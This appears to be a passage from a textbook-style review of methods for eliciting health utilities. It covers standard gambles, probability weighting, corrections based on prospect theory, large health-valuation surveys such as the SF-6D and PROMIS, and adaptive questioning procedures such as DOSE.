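The two utilities differed by 0.12 to 0.23, which is at least as large as most of the search-procedure effects described earlier. The standard-gamble utilities also rose with the duration, whereas those from the questions with two risky options hardly changed. Only the latter result supports the assumption, made by many health economists, that a state's utility is the same however long it lasts.

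### Chained gambles as a test

Chained gambles, which replace death with another bad outcome, provide another test. Suppose a patient's standard gambles give moderate pain a utility of 0.80 and severe pain 0.50. If the interviewer offers a choice between moderate pain for certain and a gamble between perfect health and severe pain, the patient should be indifferent when the probability of perfect health is 0.60, because 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80. If she says 0.75, the chained gamble gives moderate pain a utility of 0.875 instead of 0.80.

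Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues (1982), in *The Measurement of Patients' Values in Medicine*, gave 64 patients both direct and chained gambles. The values of the health states differed significantly depending on the gamble's outcomes, and the researchers concluded that the standard gamble is internally inconsistent. In this study and later ones on chronic illness, chained gambles gave higher utilities than direct ones. Surveys that use chained gambles for mild or temporary conditions may therefore overstate how good those conditions are, compared with states that people valued directly.

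### How probability weighting distorts an answer

*Probability weighting* is one explanation for the certainty effect. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, so the step from 95% to 100% matters more to them than the step from 50% to 55%. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed this formula for the weight of a probability p:

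w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight always equals the probability. In Tversky and Kahneman's data, the median γ for gains was 0.61, and at that value the two are equal when the probability is about one third.

Someone who weights probabilities in this way values a standard lottery at w(p) instead of p. Her indifference probability is therefore the p at which w(p) equals her utility. For a utility of 0.70, this is about 0.89:

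- 0.89^0.61 = 0.931 and 0.11^0.61 = 0.260, which add up to 1.192.
- 1.192^(1/0.61) = 1.333.
- 0.931 / 1.333 = 0.70.

An analyst who takes her answer at face value overstates her utility by 0.19. The table gives the answers for other utilities.

| Utility | Stated indifference probability |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.85 | 0.97 |

The woman choosing between surgery and a drug answered 0.85. If she weights probabilities like this, her utility for living with her condition is 0.65. The drug's expected utility is then 0.83 instead of 0.925, and surgery, at 0.90, becomes the better treatment.

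Weighting doesn't explain all the test results. With weighting, someone whose utilities are 0.70 for one state and 0.50 for a worse one would get 0.89 for the better state from a direct gamble, but only 0.81 from a gamble chained through the worse state. In the experiments, chained gambles gave higher values than direct ones.

### Making both options risky

McCord and de Neufville proposed avoiding the certainty effect by asking only about pairs of lotteries. Their method, from *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), has three steps when applied to health:

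1. Choose a fixed chance of the outcome, such as 50%, with death otherwise.
2. Find the chance of full health, with death otherwise, that the person considers just as good.
3. Divide this chance by the fixed one.

If the patient is indifferent at 35%, the outcome's utility is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. The question with a 35% chance in the Murcia study was of this type.

The method still needs one indifference question per outcome, so 20 utilities take 20 questions. No question depends on an earlier answer, so mistakes don't carry over. But each question is harder, because the person has to compare two gambles.

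The method also assumes that people weight the two probabilities in proportion, but under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function they don't. A patient with a utility of 0.70, offered a 35% chance of the outcome, would consider a 17% chance of full health just as good. The method would put the utility at 0.17 / 0.35 = 0.49, so the error is as large as in the standard gamble but in the opposite direction. The lower utilities in the Murcia study are therefore not necessarily more accurate.

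### The tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to make the weights cancel. They asked people to imagine that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation before knowing which. The common operation gave five more years of life with the first disease and six with the second. The new operation gave two years with the first disease, and each person named the number of years, x₁, that it would have to give with the second for the two operations to be equally good.

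Let s be the weight the person gives to having the second disease. Indifference means that

s·u(x₁) + (1 − s)·u(2) = s·u(6) + (1 − s)·u(5)

and so

s·(u(x₁) − u(6)) = (1 − s)·(u(5) − u(2))

The next question replaces the six years with x₁ and asks for a new number, x₂. The right-hand side stays the same, so x₂ must be as far above x₁ in utility as x₁ is above six years. The interviewer doesn't need to know s, or even the probability of either disease. Repeating the question gives a series of durations equally spaced in utility.

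The average answers to the four questions were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If six years has a utility of 0 and 31.5 years has a utility of 1, the three durations in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Wakker and Deneffe then measured the same scale with certainty equivalents and standard gambles. They analysed answers from 41 people, but only 20 did the standard gambles. A second experiment, with 36 people, used investments that depended on an election.

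| Utility by the tradeoff method | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, by the tradeoff method | 11.3 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Years, by certainty equivalents | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.4 |
| Standard-gamble answer for these durations | 0.535 | 0.698 | 0.875 |
| Standard-gamble answer for money | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.793 |

The standard-gamble answers were all too high, especially for years of life. Certainty equivalents differed significantly from the tradeoff results for years but not for money. Probability weighting alone cannot explain the high standard-gamble answers, because Tversky and Kahneman's function turns a utility of 0.25 into an answer of about 0.18, not 0.535. Loss aversion could help explain the rest. Wakker and Deneffe suggest another reason, that people pay more attention to probabilities when they have to give a probability as their answer.

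The tradeoff results also call for caution. Everyone answered the tradeoff questions first, and 16 of 81 people added the same number each time, perhaps as a shortcut. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so errors accumulate. If the errors added at each step are independent and equally large, the total error in the ninth answer is about three times the error in the first.

The method takes one more indifference question than the standard gamble, or 21 for 20 utilities. It assumes that the weight s stays the same and that the outcomes keep the same order within each gamble. Its greater limitation is that the person has to name an outcome that is better or worse than another by exactly the right amount. This is easy with money or years of life, but there may be no outcome that is better than a miscarriage by the amount the method requires.

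### Correcting the answers afterwards

An analyst can instead keep the standard gamble and correct its results. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed corrections based on *prospect theory*, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people choose under risk, which includes probability weighting and loss aversion. In the paper's experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between standard gambles and certainty equivalents.

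The analyst first has to decide what the person compares the outcomes with. *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) gives a formula for each case, using γ = 0.61 for gains, γ = 0.69 for losses, and a loss-aversion factor λ of 2.25. The table applies the formulas to the woman who stated 0.85, where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights of gains and losses.

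| How she sees the gamble | Formula for the utility | Her utility | Expected utility of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | p | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| Both outcomes are losses | 1 − w⁻(1 − p) | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Both outcomes are gains | w⁺(p) | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| A cure is a gain and death is a loss | w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)) | 0.57 | 0.79 |

Surgery has an expected utility of 0.90, so all three corrections change the recommendation. But the corrected utilities differ by up to 0.21, and a treatment with a slightly different risk would be best under some corrections and not others.

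Van Osch and colleagues think the last case is the most plausible, because the certain outcome stays fixed and their instructions asked people to imagine it as their current health. They tried all the formulas on answers from 43 healthy people about six states of rheumatoid arthritis. The formula that treats both outcomes as gains brought the standard-gamble utilities closest to those from the time trade-off, while the last formula gave lower utilities. They argue that the lower utilities may still be more accurate, because the time trade-off is also biased upward.

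Using published values of γ and λ requires no extra questions, but it assumes that every patient resembles the average participant in the experiment that produced those values. The correction is sensitive to γ. If γ were 0.92 instead of 0.61, a person with a utility of 0.70 would state 0.72, which would need almost no correction.

### Whether corrected utilities agree better

Bleichrodt and colleagues' Murcia study was a harder test than the 2001 experiment because it compared five methods. With two health states and three durations, there were 60 comparisons between pairs of methods. The methods differed significantly in 44 of them under expected utility theory with the usual assumption that each year of life counts equally. Correcting with Tversky and Kahneman's values reduced this to 33. Choosing the values that made the five methods agree as closely as possible reduced it to 15, but that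 overstates how well the correction works, since the researchers fitted it to the same answers they used to test it.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured each person's loss aversion, probability weights and utility for years of life separately, and used these measurements to correct their answers. They analysed the answers of 97 students in Rotterdam, who valued three health states by both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. Before correction, the standard gamble gave higher averages than the time trade-off, by 0.085, 0.101 and 0.128. After correction, the differences were 0.014, 0.014 and 0.039, and none was statistically significant.

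The individual measurements seem to have mattered, because gaps of about 0.1 remained when Lipman and colleagues instead fitted standard curves to each student's answers. The fitted curves apparently missed much of the weighting. Their median γ for gains was 0.92, which implies very little distortion, yet correcting only for the measured weights lowered the standard-gamble average for the mildest state from 0.75 to 0.64.

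Agreement between two averages doesn't show that either is right. The full correction reduced the mildest state's standard-gamble average to 0.51 and its time trade-off average to 0.49, while the official Dutch value is 0.876. Some of that difference comes from using young, healthy students and a different procedure, since their time trade-off average was only 0.665 before correction. The study also compared group averages, so it doesn't show that the two methods agreed for each student. A doctor advising one patient would need that individual agreement.

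Measuring the corrections takes a long time. Lipman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 55 minutes, and the weights alone required certainty equivalents at five probabilities for gains and five for losses. The analyst needs to do this only once per person, so the time per outcome falls as the number of outcomes grows. For a patient with one decision to make, the correction would take far longer than the original question. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, extended the approach to 150 members of the public, but for the time trade-off, not gambles.

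### If the axioms are a standard to meet

Many decision analysts would accept all this evidence and still use expected utility theory, because they regard the axioms as describing how people should choose, not how they do. In their view, if a patient's answers conflict, the analyst should point this out and help her decide what she really prefers. Wakker and Deneffe intended their method mainly for this kind of interview, and they cite evidence that people find the process more acceptable when they learn about their inconsistencies and can revise their answers.

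This is a good reason to calculate with expected utilities, but it doesn't make uncorrected answers accurate. As Bleichrodt and colleagues argue, finding out someone's utilities is a descriptive task, even if the purpose is to give her rational advice. The 2001 paper therefore recommends numerical corrections only when an interactive session to resolve the inconsistencies isn't possible.

Reflection may not resolve these inconsistencies either. In the experiment with $45 and $100, the researchers gave people with inconsistent choices a chance to revise them. According to Farquhar, most were mildly embarrassed, but very few wanted to change their choices. Some people may value certainty itself, for example because it spares them worry. Correcting their choices would then remove something they care about. The analyst could include the worry in the description of the gamble's outcomes, but would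 then have more outcomes to measure.

Farquhar recommends using more than one method, because someone can give consistent answers to one type of question by following a convenient rule. An analyst who uses gambles between neighbouring outcomes, for example, can add gambles between outcomes two places away and find the utilities that best fit all the answers. For 20 outcomes between the anchors, this adds 18 indifference questions to the first 20. But all these questions include a guaranteed outcome, so they could share the same bias. Measuring every outcome by lottery equivalents as well would be a better check, but it would double the number of yes/no questions that bisection needs, from 100 to 200.

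A much shorter check is possible when only one decision matters. The woman's choice between surgery and the drug depends on whether her utility is above 0.80, so the interviewer offers her condition for certain against an 80% chance of a cure. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, she will prefer her condition whenever its utility is above 0.61, and repeating the question will not reveal the mistake. The interviewer can add a second question that halves both chances of avoiding death, comparing a 50% chance of living with the condition with a 40% chance of a cure. Under expected utility theory the threshold is still 0.80, but with these weights it rises from 0.61 to 0.88. If she chooses her condition both times, the drug is the better treatment with or without the weighting, and if she chooses the cure both times, surgery is. If her answers differ, the recommendation depends on how she weights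 probabilities.

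## Health surveys and how many gambles people are asked

Extra questions that check for bias are useful only if people will answer them. Health economists have asked thousands of people standard-gamble questions, usually to find the average utilities needed to calculate quality-adjusted life years. Their surveys show how many outcomes a person can value in one sitting and what problems come up.

### Six to fourteen outcomes per person

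Surveys about cancer treatment often ask each person about a dozen outcomes. *Population preference values for treatment outcomes in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia* (Beusterien, Davies and colleagues, 2010) is based on in-person interviews with members of the British public. *Societal preference values for advanced melanoma health states* (Beusterien, Szabo and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar survey in the United Kingdom and Australia. Dewitt, Feeny and colleagues (2018) ran a larger survey online for *Estimation of a Preference-Based Summary Score*, to get utilities for PROMIS, a set of health questionnaires funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The table compares these surveys with four mentioned earlier.

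| Survey | People | Outcomes per person | Search procedure | Drop-out or inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues, seizures | 302 | 11 | list of 11 gambles | 3% did not understand the task |
| *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* | 40 | 7, with two sets of anchors | titration from the top | 1 person left early |
| Blome and colleagues, melanoma treatment | 150 | 6 | one open question | 11% put outcomes in an illogical order |
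| Beusterien and colleagues, melanoma | 140 | 13 | ping-pong | no rate published |
| Beusterien and colleagues, leukaemia | 93 | 12 | ping-pong | 4% gave three or more illogical answers |
| Dewitt and colleagues, PROMIS | 1,779 | 13 or 14 | series of yes/no questions | 35% left before the end |
| *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* | 112 | 18 sets of states over 14 months | titration from the bottom | 59% skipped the average set |

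Of these studies, only the breast reconstruction study timed the gambles separately, and its figures conflict. The abstract gives 20–40 minutes, but the results section gives an average of 12 minutes and a range of 9 to 17. At the slowest, seven outcomes in 40 minutes, patients valued about ten outcomes an hour, the same pace as in Kuppermann's prenatal interviews. At the 12-minute average, they valued 35 an hour. The patients already knew the outcomes well because they had just spent about seven minutes ranking and rating them.

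Dewitt and colleagues' respondents were also quick. The median person took 25 minutes for the whole survey, which included questions about their own health and a rating of every state before the gambles. In pretests, the researchers found that nobody could read the instructions thoughtfully and finish in under 15 minutes. Of the 1,164 people who completed the survey, 181 took less time than that, so the researchers discarded their answers.

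Few people seem to give up because of the gambles. Of the 615 people who agreed to take part in the PROMIS survey but did not finish, 331 left before valuing anything and only 37 left during the gambles. Dewitt and colleagues still worry that those who leave may have different preferences from those who stay.

Getting people to come back is harder. The internet panel's organisers wrote to 5,320 people, and 112 (2.1%) attended the three-hour training session. Members who valued one state in a set nearly always finished the set, but on average only 41% of the panel took part in each set, and 25 members formally withdrew in the first year. The reward was small, a lottery for £50 gift vouchers, so better pay might have kept more members. An interviewer who plans to ask new questions for every new decision should still expect to lose people between sessions.

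The inconsistency rates are hard to compare because the studies counted inconsistency differently. Blome and colleagues excluded anyone who put the outcomes in an illogical order, for example by valuing blindness in both eyes above blindness in one. That removed 11.3% of their patients, almost the same share as in the American ping-pong interviews they were replicating (11.2%). The leukaemia survey excluded people only after three illogical answers, so its 4% doesn't show that its respondents were more consistent. Robinson and colleagues' software blocked inconsistent answers within a list of gambles, but respondents could still value weekly seizures above yearly ones because these were on separate lists. The paper doesn't report how many did. It gives only averages, which are in the expected order.

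Many people who complete the task find it unpleasant or difficult. In the seizure survey, 56% called the gambles difficult or a little difficult, although 97% said they understood them at least partially. Nine of the 40 breast cancer patients had questions or concerns about the procedure or its length. In Blome and colleagues' study, 22% of melanoma patients said the questions upset them, compared with 15% in the American interviews. Patients may also be harder to recruit than the general public. Robinson and colleagues hoped to recruit 100 people with experience of seizures, but only eight completed the survey.

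### Putting a value on combinations nobody has valued

A dozen outcomes per person is enough for some decisions, but far too few for most descriptions of health. The leukaemia survey had this problem on a small scale, because four responses to treatment and six side effects make 24 combinations, which Beusterien and colleagues thought too many to ask about. Their respondents therefore valued each side effect only in combination with stable disease. Severe pneumonia lowered the average utility of stable disease from 0.78 to 0.58. The researchers suggest subtracting the same 0.20 from the other states, so a complete response with severe pneumonia gets 0.91 − 0.20 = 0.71, although no respondent valued that combination.

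This assumes an additive utility function, which the melanoma survey gives reason to doubt. Severe side effects lowered the average utility by 0.13 to 0.17, but by only 0.08 or 0.09 when they were described as a sign that the treatment was working. How much people mind a side effect can therefore depend on what they infer from it about the treatment.

General health questionnaires describe far more combinations. The SF-6D covers six aspects of health with four to six levels each, which gives 6 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 5 × 5 = 18,000 states. At ten states an hour, one person would need about 1,800 hours to value them all, roughly a year of full-time work.

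### The SF-6D: a few states each and a regression

In *The Estimation of a Preference-Based Measure of Health from the SF-36*, Brazier, Roberts and Deverill (2002) divided the gambles among 836 members of the British public. Interviewers visited them at home and asked each person six standard-gamble questions, using the ping-pong method. Five of the gambles had the questionnaire's worst health state as the bad outcome. The sixth compared that state with death, so that the other five answers could be placed on a scale that included death.

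The survey covered 249 of the 18,000 states. Estimating an additive function takes only 49, if the researchers choose states that let them separate the effects of the six aspects. Brazier and colleagues added 200 more so that they could look for interactions and check their predictions. But they could afford only about 800 interviews, so each state got an average of 15 valuations. A smaller survey in Lebanon, which *Analysis of SF-6D Health State Utility Scores* uses, covered only 49 states.

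The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much to subtract from 1 for each level of each aspect. Their recommended version has 25 of these deductions, plus one more for any state with at least one severe problem. The table applies this version to one of the states in the survey.

| Part of the description | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Health limits moderate activities a lot | 0.040 |
| Physical health limits the kind of work | 0.053 |
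| Health limits social activities most of the time | 0.070 |
| Pain interferes moderately with work | 0.056 |
| Tense or low a little of the time | 0.049 |
| A lot of energy all of the time | 0 |
| At least one severe problem | 0.070 |
| Total | 0.338 |

The predicted utility is 1 − 0.338 = 0.662. The 16 people who valued this state gave it 0.59 on average, so the prediction is about 0.07 too high. That error is typical, as predictions for the 249 states were off by 0.073 on average. Of these predictions, 51 were off by more than 0.10.

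Chance could explain much of the prediction error. Answers about the same state typically had a standard deviation of around 0.32, so an average of 15 answers would miss the population's average by about 0.07 even if the regression were perfect. But the predictions for very poor states tend to be too high. Eight people gave one such state an average of 0.10, while the deductions put it at 0.37. Brazier and colleagues found this tendency in all their models. It makes treatments for the sickest people look less valuable than they should. The researchers measured the errors on the states they had used to fit the regression, so predictions for the other 17,751 may be worse.

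The design also led to many exclusions. The researchers excluded 130 people who had not valued the worst state, because without that answer they could not place the other five states on a scale that includes death. They excluded another nine for too many missing answers and 86 for giving all five states the same value, which they took as a sign of misunderstanding. That left 611 people. Those excluded were older on average (51 versus 46), and more of them had no qualifications (37% versus 30%). Interviewers who use chained gambles should therefore take most care over the question that links the scales, since every other answer depends on it.

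### PROMIS and the Health Utilities Index: fitting a function

Brazier and colleagues chose regression partly because a multi-attribute function requires people to value *corner states*, in which one aspect of health is at its worst and all the others are at their best. Some of the SF-6D's corner states are hard to believe. For example, a person who has great difficulty bathing and dressing would very likely have problems with work or social life too.

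Dewitt and colleagues chose seven aspects of health that people could at least imagine varying separately: cognition, depression, fatigue, pain, physical function, sleep and social roles. Their survey described eight levels of sleep and nine of each other aspect, giving about 4.25 million combinations. They asked about only 59 of these, as well as death. Each person valued the six or seven intermediate levels of one randomly chosen aspect, then three corner states, three states with several problems, and either death or the worst possible state, whichever they preferred.

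On a scale where the worst possible state is a loss of 1, the average losses for the seven corner states ranged from 0.563 for sleep to 0.688 for physical function. The researchers used a multiplicative function because the losses add up to 4.45, and an additive function would require them to add up to 1.

The interaction constant came to −0.999, which is so close to −1 that the formula essentially multiplies the values each problem leaves. The worst level of pain leaves 0.347 and the worst level of depression leaves 0.334, so a person with both has 0.347 × 0.334 ≈ 0.116. Rescaling so that death is zero gives a utility of about 0.10. Adding the two losses instead would give 1.319, which is more than the loss from having all seven problems at their worst.

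The corner states' losses are suspiciously similar. Dewitt and colleagues suggest that people may find these states about equally bad, or that many found the gambles too difficult to distinguish between the states. The paper compares the utilities that result from different rules for excluding careless answers. These correlate at 0.98 or higher, so the choice of rule makes little difference. The paper doesn't test the function's predictions against directly valued states, so the function could still be wrong about combinations of problems.

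A Japanese version of the Health Utilities Index Mark 3, a questionnaire that covers eight aspects of health and describes 972,000 states, had a better test. Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, fitted its utility function to answers from 774 people. To ask fewer gambles, they had people rate states on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone valued three reference states with both ratings and gambles, and the researchers used these to convert the other ratings into utilities. For people who thought the worst state was no better than death, a rating halfway up the scale became a utility of 0.60.

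Another 263 people then valued 53 states directly. The *intraclass correlation* between their average utilities and the function's predictions was 0.742, where 1 means perfect agreement. Their answers weren't used to fit the function, so this is a harder test than the one for the SF-6D. But a correlation doesn't show how far off the prediction for a particular state is likely to be.

| | SF-6D | PROMIS-Preference | Health Utilities Index Mark 3, Japan |
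|---|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 18,000 | about 4.25 million | 972,000 |
| States valued to fit the function | 249 | 59 | mostly by ratings |
| People included | 611 | 983 | 774, plus 263 for the test |
| Gambles per person | 6 | 13 or 14 | a few, plus ratings |
| Accuracy of predictions | average error of 0.073 | not tested | intraclass correlation of 0.742 |

The PROMIS function covers over 200 times as many health states as the SF-6D, although people valued only about a quarter as many states to build it. It can do this because it relies much more heavily on assumptions about how health problems combine.

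### The average and the individual patient

All three functions describe a population, which suits the decisions about public spending that the researchers had in mind. For example, *Comparative- and Cost-Effectiveness Research Determining the Optimal Intervention for Advancing Transgender Women*, the plan for a trial of HIV care, uses PROMIS-Preference to calculate quality-adjusted life years. Participants describe their own health and are assigned the American public's average utility for that description.

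A doctor who used such an average to advise one patient could easily give the wrong advice. Ten people in the SF-6D survey valued a state with little energy, some pain, limits on work and a very restricted social life. The mean was 0.70, but the median was 0.94, because a few very low answers, including one of 0.06, pulled the mean down. Suppose an operation cures 80% of patients in this state and kills the rest. Everyone should have it if the mean is the guide, since 0.80 is more than 0.70. But at least half of the ten valued the state at 0.94 or more, so each of them would lose at least 0.14 by having it.

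This state is an extreme case, but wide disagreement was normal. In Brazier and colleagues' regressions, the description of a state explained 58% of the variation in average utilities, but only 20% of the variation in individual answers. A larger survey would estimate the average more precisely, but individual patients' utilities would still differ from it just as much.

The breast cancer patients also differed widely. Their median utility for having no reconstruction was 0.86, but one patient's was 0.10. The medians for the two kinds of reconstruction were almost equal, at 0.95 with implants and 0.94 with the patient's own tissue. The choice may still matter to individual patients, since 18 of the 40 women ranked a fair result among their top three or an excellent one among their bottom three.

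Average utilities also depend on the population. The worst state in the Health Utilities Index Mark 3 has a utility of −0.002 in Japan and −0.36 in Canada. In the melanoma survey, the average utility for worsening disease was 0.59 in the United Kingdom and 0.47 in Australia, although the researchers used the same descriptions and procedure in both countries.

### Checking answers without a true utility

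Surveys show how often real people misunderstand the gamble, get upset or leave for another appointment. An adaptive interview has to cope with the same problems, which don't arise with simulated patients. Surveys also show how much utilities vary between people, and a program needs this information to start from a realistic prior.

The large surveys are less useful than their size suggests for predicting a patient's later answers from her first few. Each SF-6D respondent valued only six states, so the data contain little information about how one person's utilities vary together. A clinic would learn more per person from longer interviews like Kuppermann's, but it would need many more of them.

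A survey cannot show how much worse off people would be if they followed its utilities instead of their true ones, because nobody knows the true ones. Prediction errors only compare some answers with others. If the ping-pong procedure made everyone understate how good the health states were, the regression would fit the understated values and could still have an average error of 0.073. Checks for illogical order would also miss the bias, because the states would still be in the right order.

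Researchers also have to decide which answers to believe. The 86 people who gave five SF-6D states the same value may have misunderstood the gamble, or some may have cared mainly about staying alive. Dewitt and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 5% of answers for each state, and acknowledged that some of these may have been thoughtful but unusual. Discarding them hardly changes an average, but the average is most misleading for patients with unusual preferences.

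Surveys could partly check each person's utilities by comparing them with that person's choices between treatments, as Yntema and Klem did with pilots. The same bias could affect both tasks, but the comparison would test whether the utilities are good enough to advise the person who gave them.

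## Adaptive questioning tried on live respondents

Interviewers in health surveys usually follow a fixed search procedure to find the value a respondent places on each outcome in turn. A few researchers have instead had a program choose among many possible questions, as in the simulated interviews, and asked real people the questions it chose. Most of these tests come from experimental economics, where participants choose between amounts of money and may receive what they choose, so their answers have consequences. Researchers can also compare those answers with later choices. But money is an easier subject than health, because almost everyone prefers more of it.

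### Bounds on a whole curve

Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues, in *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, developed a procedure that measures a whole curve at once, such as a person's utility for every amount between €10 and €120. For each amount, the program keeps an upper and a lower limit, the highest and lowest utilities that fit the answers so far. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find the amount with the largest gap between its limits.
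2. Offer that amount for certain against a gamble between €120 and €10, with the chance of €120 halfway between the limits.
3. Use the answer to recalculate the limits for every amount.

The program stops when the largest gap is no wider than a chosen width, such as 0.1. It then picks the curve that satisfies the answers by the largest margin.

As in Benabbou and Perny's simulations, the procedure saves questions because an answer about one amount also limits the possible utilities of other amounts. If someone prefers €54 to a 40% chance of €120, her utility for €54 is at least 0.40, and so is her utility for any larger amount. Bertani and colleagues also assume that the utility curve is a weighted average of a few smooth, rising curves. Each answer restricts the possible weights, and the procedure finds the new limits by linear programming.

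Suppose there are three such curves, √s, s and s², where s is an amount's position in the range, from 0 at €10 to 1 at €120. Before any questions, the gap is largest near €54 (s = 0.4), where the utility lies between 0.16 and 0.63. The first gamble therefore offers a 40% chance of €120. If the person prefers the €54, the lower limit for €54 rises to 0.40, and the lower limit for €98 rises from 0.64 to 0.77. The upper limit for €98 is still 0.89, so its gap has halved even though the program has not asked about that amount.

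### What the laboratory test measured

Bertani and colleagues tested the procedure in Paris with 71 people, who received €5 for taking part. Eight of them were also paid the outcome of one of their choices, an average of €107 each.

This experiment measured each person's probability weighting curve, not their utility. The researchers assumed that utility was linear, so €65, halfway between €10 and €120, had a utility of 0.5. If someone prefers €65 for certain to a 60% chance of €120 and €10 otherwise, for example, the weight she gives to 60% is at most 0.5.

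Bertani and colleagues report that going through the procedure twice would take 21 questions on average, compared with 25 for bisection, so one run takes ten or eleven. They mention the double run only as a possible way of dealing with mistakes, and the participants did not do it. The procedure needs fewer questions partly because it assumes a shape for the curve, which again leaves only four unknown numbers, while bisection measures separate points and assumes nothing about how they connect.

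*Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations* also describes an online experiment with a representative sample. In that experiment, the procedure predicted people's answers to new questions more accurately than the alternatives did, which is better evidence than a close fit to answers it had already used.

The researchers tested the utility version on one simulated respondent that made no mistakes and gave every probability its correct weight. After ten questions, the largest gap was about 0.07, and the estimated curve differed from the true one by 0.018 on average.

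Each version of the procedure thus measures one curve by assuming that the other is a straight line. To check the assumption of linear utility, Bertani and colleagues had another 60 people online first complete Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method, which took up to 20 extra choices. They described each person's utility for an amount z as z^γ, where γ = 1 means utility is linear. The average γ was 1.07, not significantly different from 1. More than half of the participants had a γ between 0.9 and 1.1, but the rest were further from 1, so a straight line describes the average better than it describes them.

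Using the measured utilities didn't improve the predictions of later choices, so linear utility seems a tolerable assumption for small sums of money. The predictions were slightly but not significantly worse, and the researchers suggest this was because people were paying less attention by the end of the longer session.

### Ten questions, repeated six months later

*Dynamically optimized sequential experimentation* (DOSE) allows for mistaken answers from the first question. Stephanie Wang and colleagues described it in a 2010 working paper, and Toubia, Johnson and colleagues used a very similar method in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences* (2013). In the largest test, *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (2018), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults online and questioned 1,465 of them again about six months later.

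DOSE describes each person by a few numbers. A gain of x dollars is worth x^ρ to her, and a loss of x dollars is worth −λ·x^ρ. She is risk averse about gains if ρ is below 1, and loss averse if λ is above 1. Another number describes how consistently she chooses the option she values more. For the median respondent, ρ was about 0.69, so an even chance of $10 or nothing was worth as much to that person as $3.66 for certain.

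DOSE starts by treating all values within a wide range as equally likely. It asks the question expected to give the most information about the person's numbers, updates the probabilities of those values, and repeats. It chooses questions without reference to any particular decision, whereas value of information would count only information that could change a decision.

Everyone answered ten questions about gambles and ten about whether to receive money sooner or later. All the gambles had even odds, so the program did not have to estimate probability weights. But if people give a 50% chance too little weight, its estimates of their utility will wrongly include that effect.

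The survey also measured the same attitudes with *price lists*, in which people compare one option with a series of amounts. The table shows the correlations between people's results in the first survey and their results in the second.

| | DOSE | Price lists |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 0.45 | 0.29 and 0.26 |
| Patience | 0.47 | 0.28 and 0.20 |
| Loss aversion | 0.40 | not measured |

DOSE was also faster. The median person took 115 seconds for the ten gamble questions, compared with 259 seconds for the instructions and the first price list. People with low scores on cognitive tests took longer than people with high scores on the price lists, but not on DOSE.

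DOSE, the less noisy measure, also revealed a relationship between risk aversion and cognitive test scores that the price lists missed. The correlation was −0.21 with DOSE and −0.04 with price lists. The later paper *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* counts this among the method's advantages.

Adaptive questioning may not have caused the improvement, because DOSE also asked simpler questions, combined more answers and allowed for mistakes when calculating the results. A fixed set of ten similar questions, analysed in the same way, would have been a fairer comparison. A correlation of 0.45 is also modest, because one set of results accounts for only about 20% of the variation in the other. It may be low partly because some people's attitudes changed in six months, but a doctor would want better agreement before relying on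 ten answers from one patient.

In this survey the median λ was 0.98, and 53% of people gave losses less weight than gains, whereas the corrections discussed earlier assumed that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. The method probably doesn't explain the difference, since DOSE gave a median of 1.99 among 439 participants in laboratory studies. The survey used small sums, so its results may not apply to illness or death, but they still make it risky to correct every patient's answers with 2.25, a figure that came mostly from students.

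### Whether the savings survive human error

Chapman and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by reusing the answers of 120 students from two earlier experiments. Each student had answered the same 140 questions, which were similar to those in the survey. The program picked one of these questions, received the student's original answer, and used it to pick the next.

After 20 questions, DOSE's estimates differed from those based on all 140 answers by an average of 12%, compared with 21–22% when the questions were asked in random order. Random questioning needed about 45 answers for loss aversion and 55 for risk aversion to match DOSE's accuracy after 20.

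The students' answers included their mistakes, so a saving of more than half is possible despite ordinary human error. But the students had answered in the original order, not the program's. If an adaptive sequence confuses people or anchors their answers, this comparison would not show it. Nor would it show any bias that affected all 140 answers, because accuracy was measured against those answers.

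The saving is much smaller than in the simulated medical interviews, which stopped once the recommendation was good enough. That stopping rule produced the largest simulated savings, but none of the live tests described here used it. DOSE asked everyone the same number of questions, and Bertani and colleagues' program continued until it had estimated the whole curve to the chosen width.

Some adaptive experiments use far more questions because they have a harder aim. *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments* (Cavagnaro, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for selecting gambles that help show which theory of choice is right, and tests it in simulations. Chapman and colleagues report that two of the group's studies used 80 and 101 questions.

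Ray, Golovin and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)*, needed only 30 choices to classify most participants as either maximizing expected money or following one of two versions of prospect theory. They used the rule described earlier for separating pairs of possibilities, but applied it to theories instead of decisions. Even 30 choices would be a long preliminary to a medical interview that might need only six questions.

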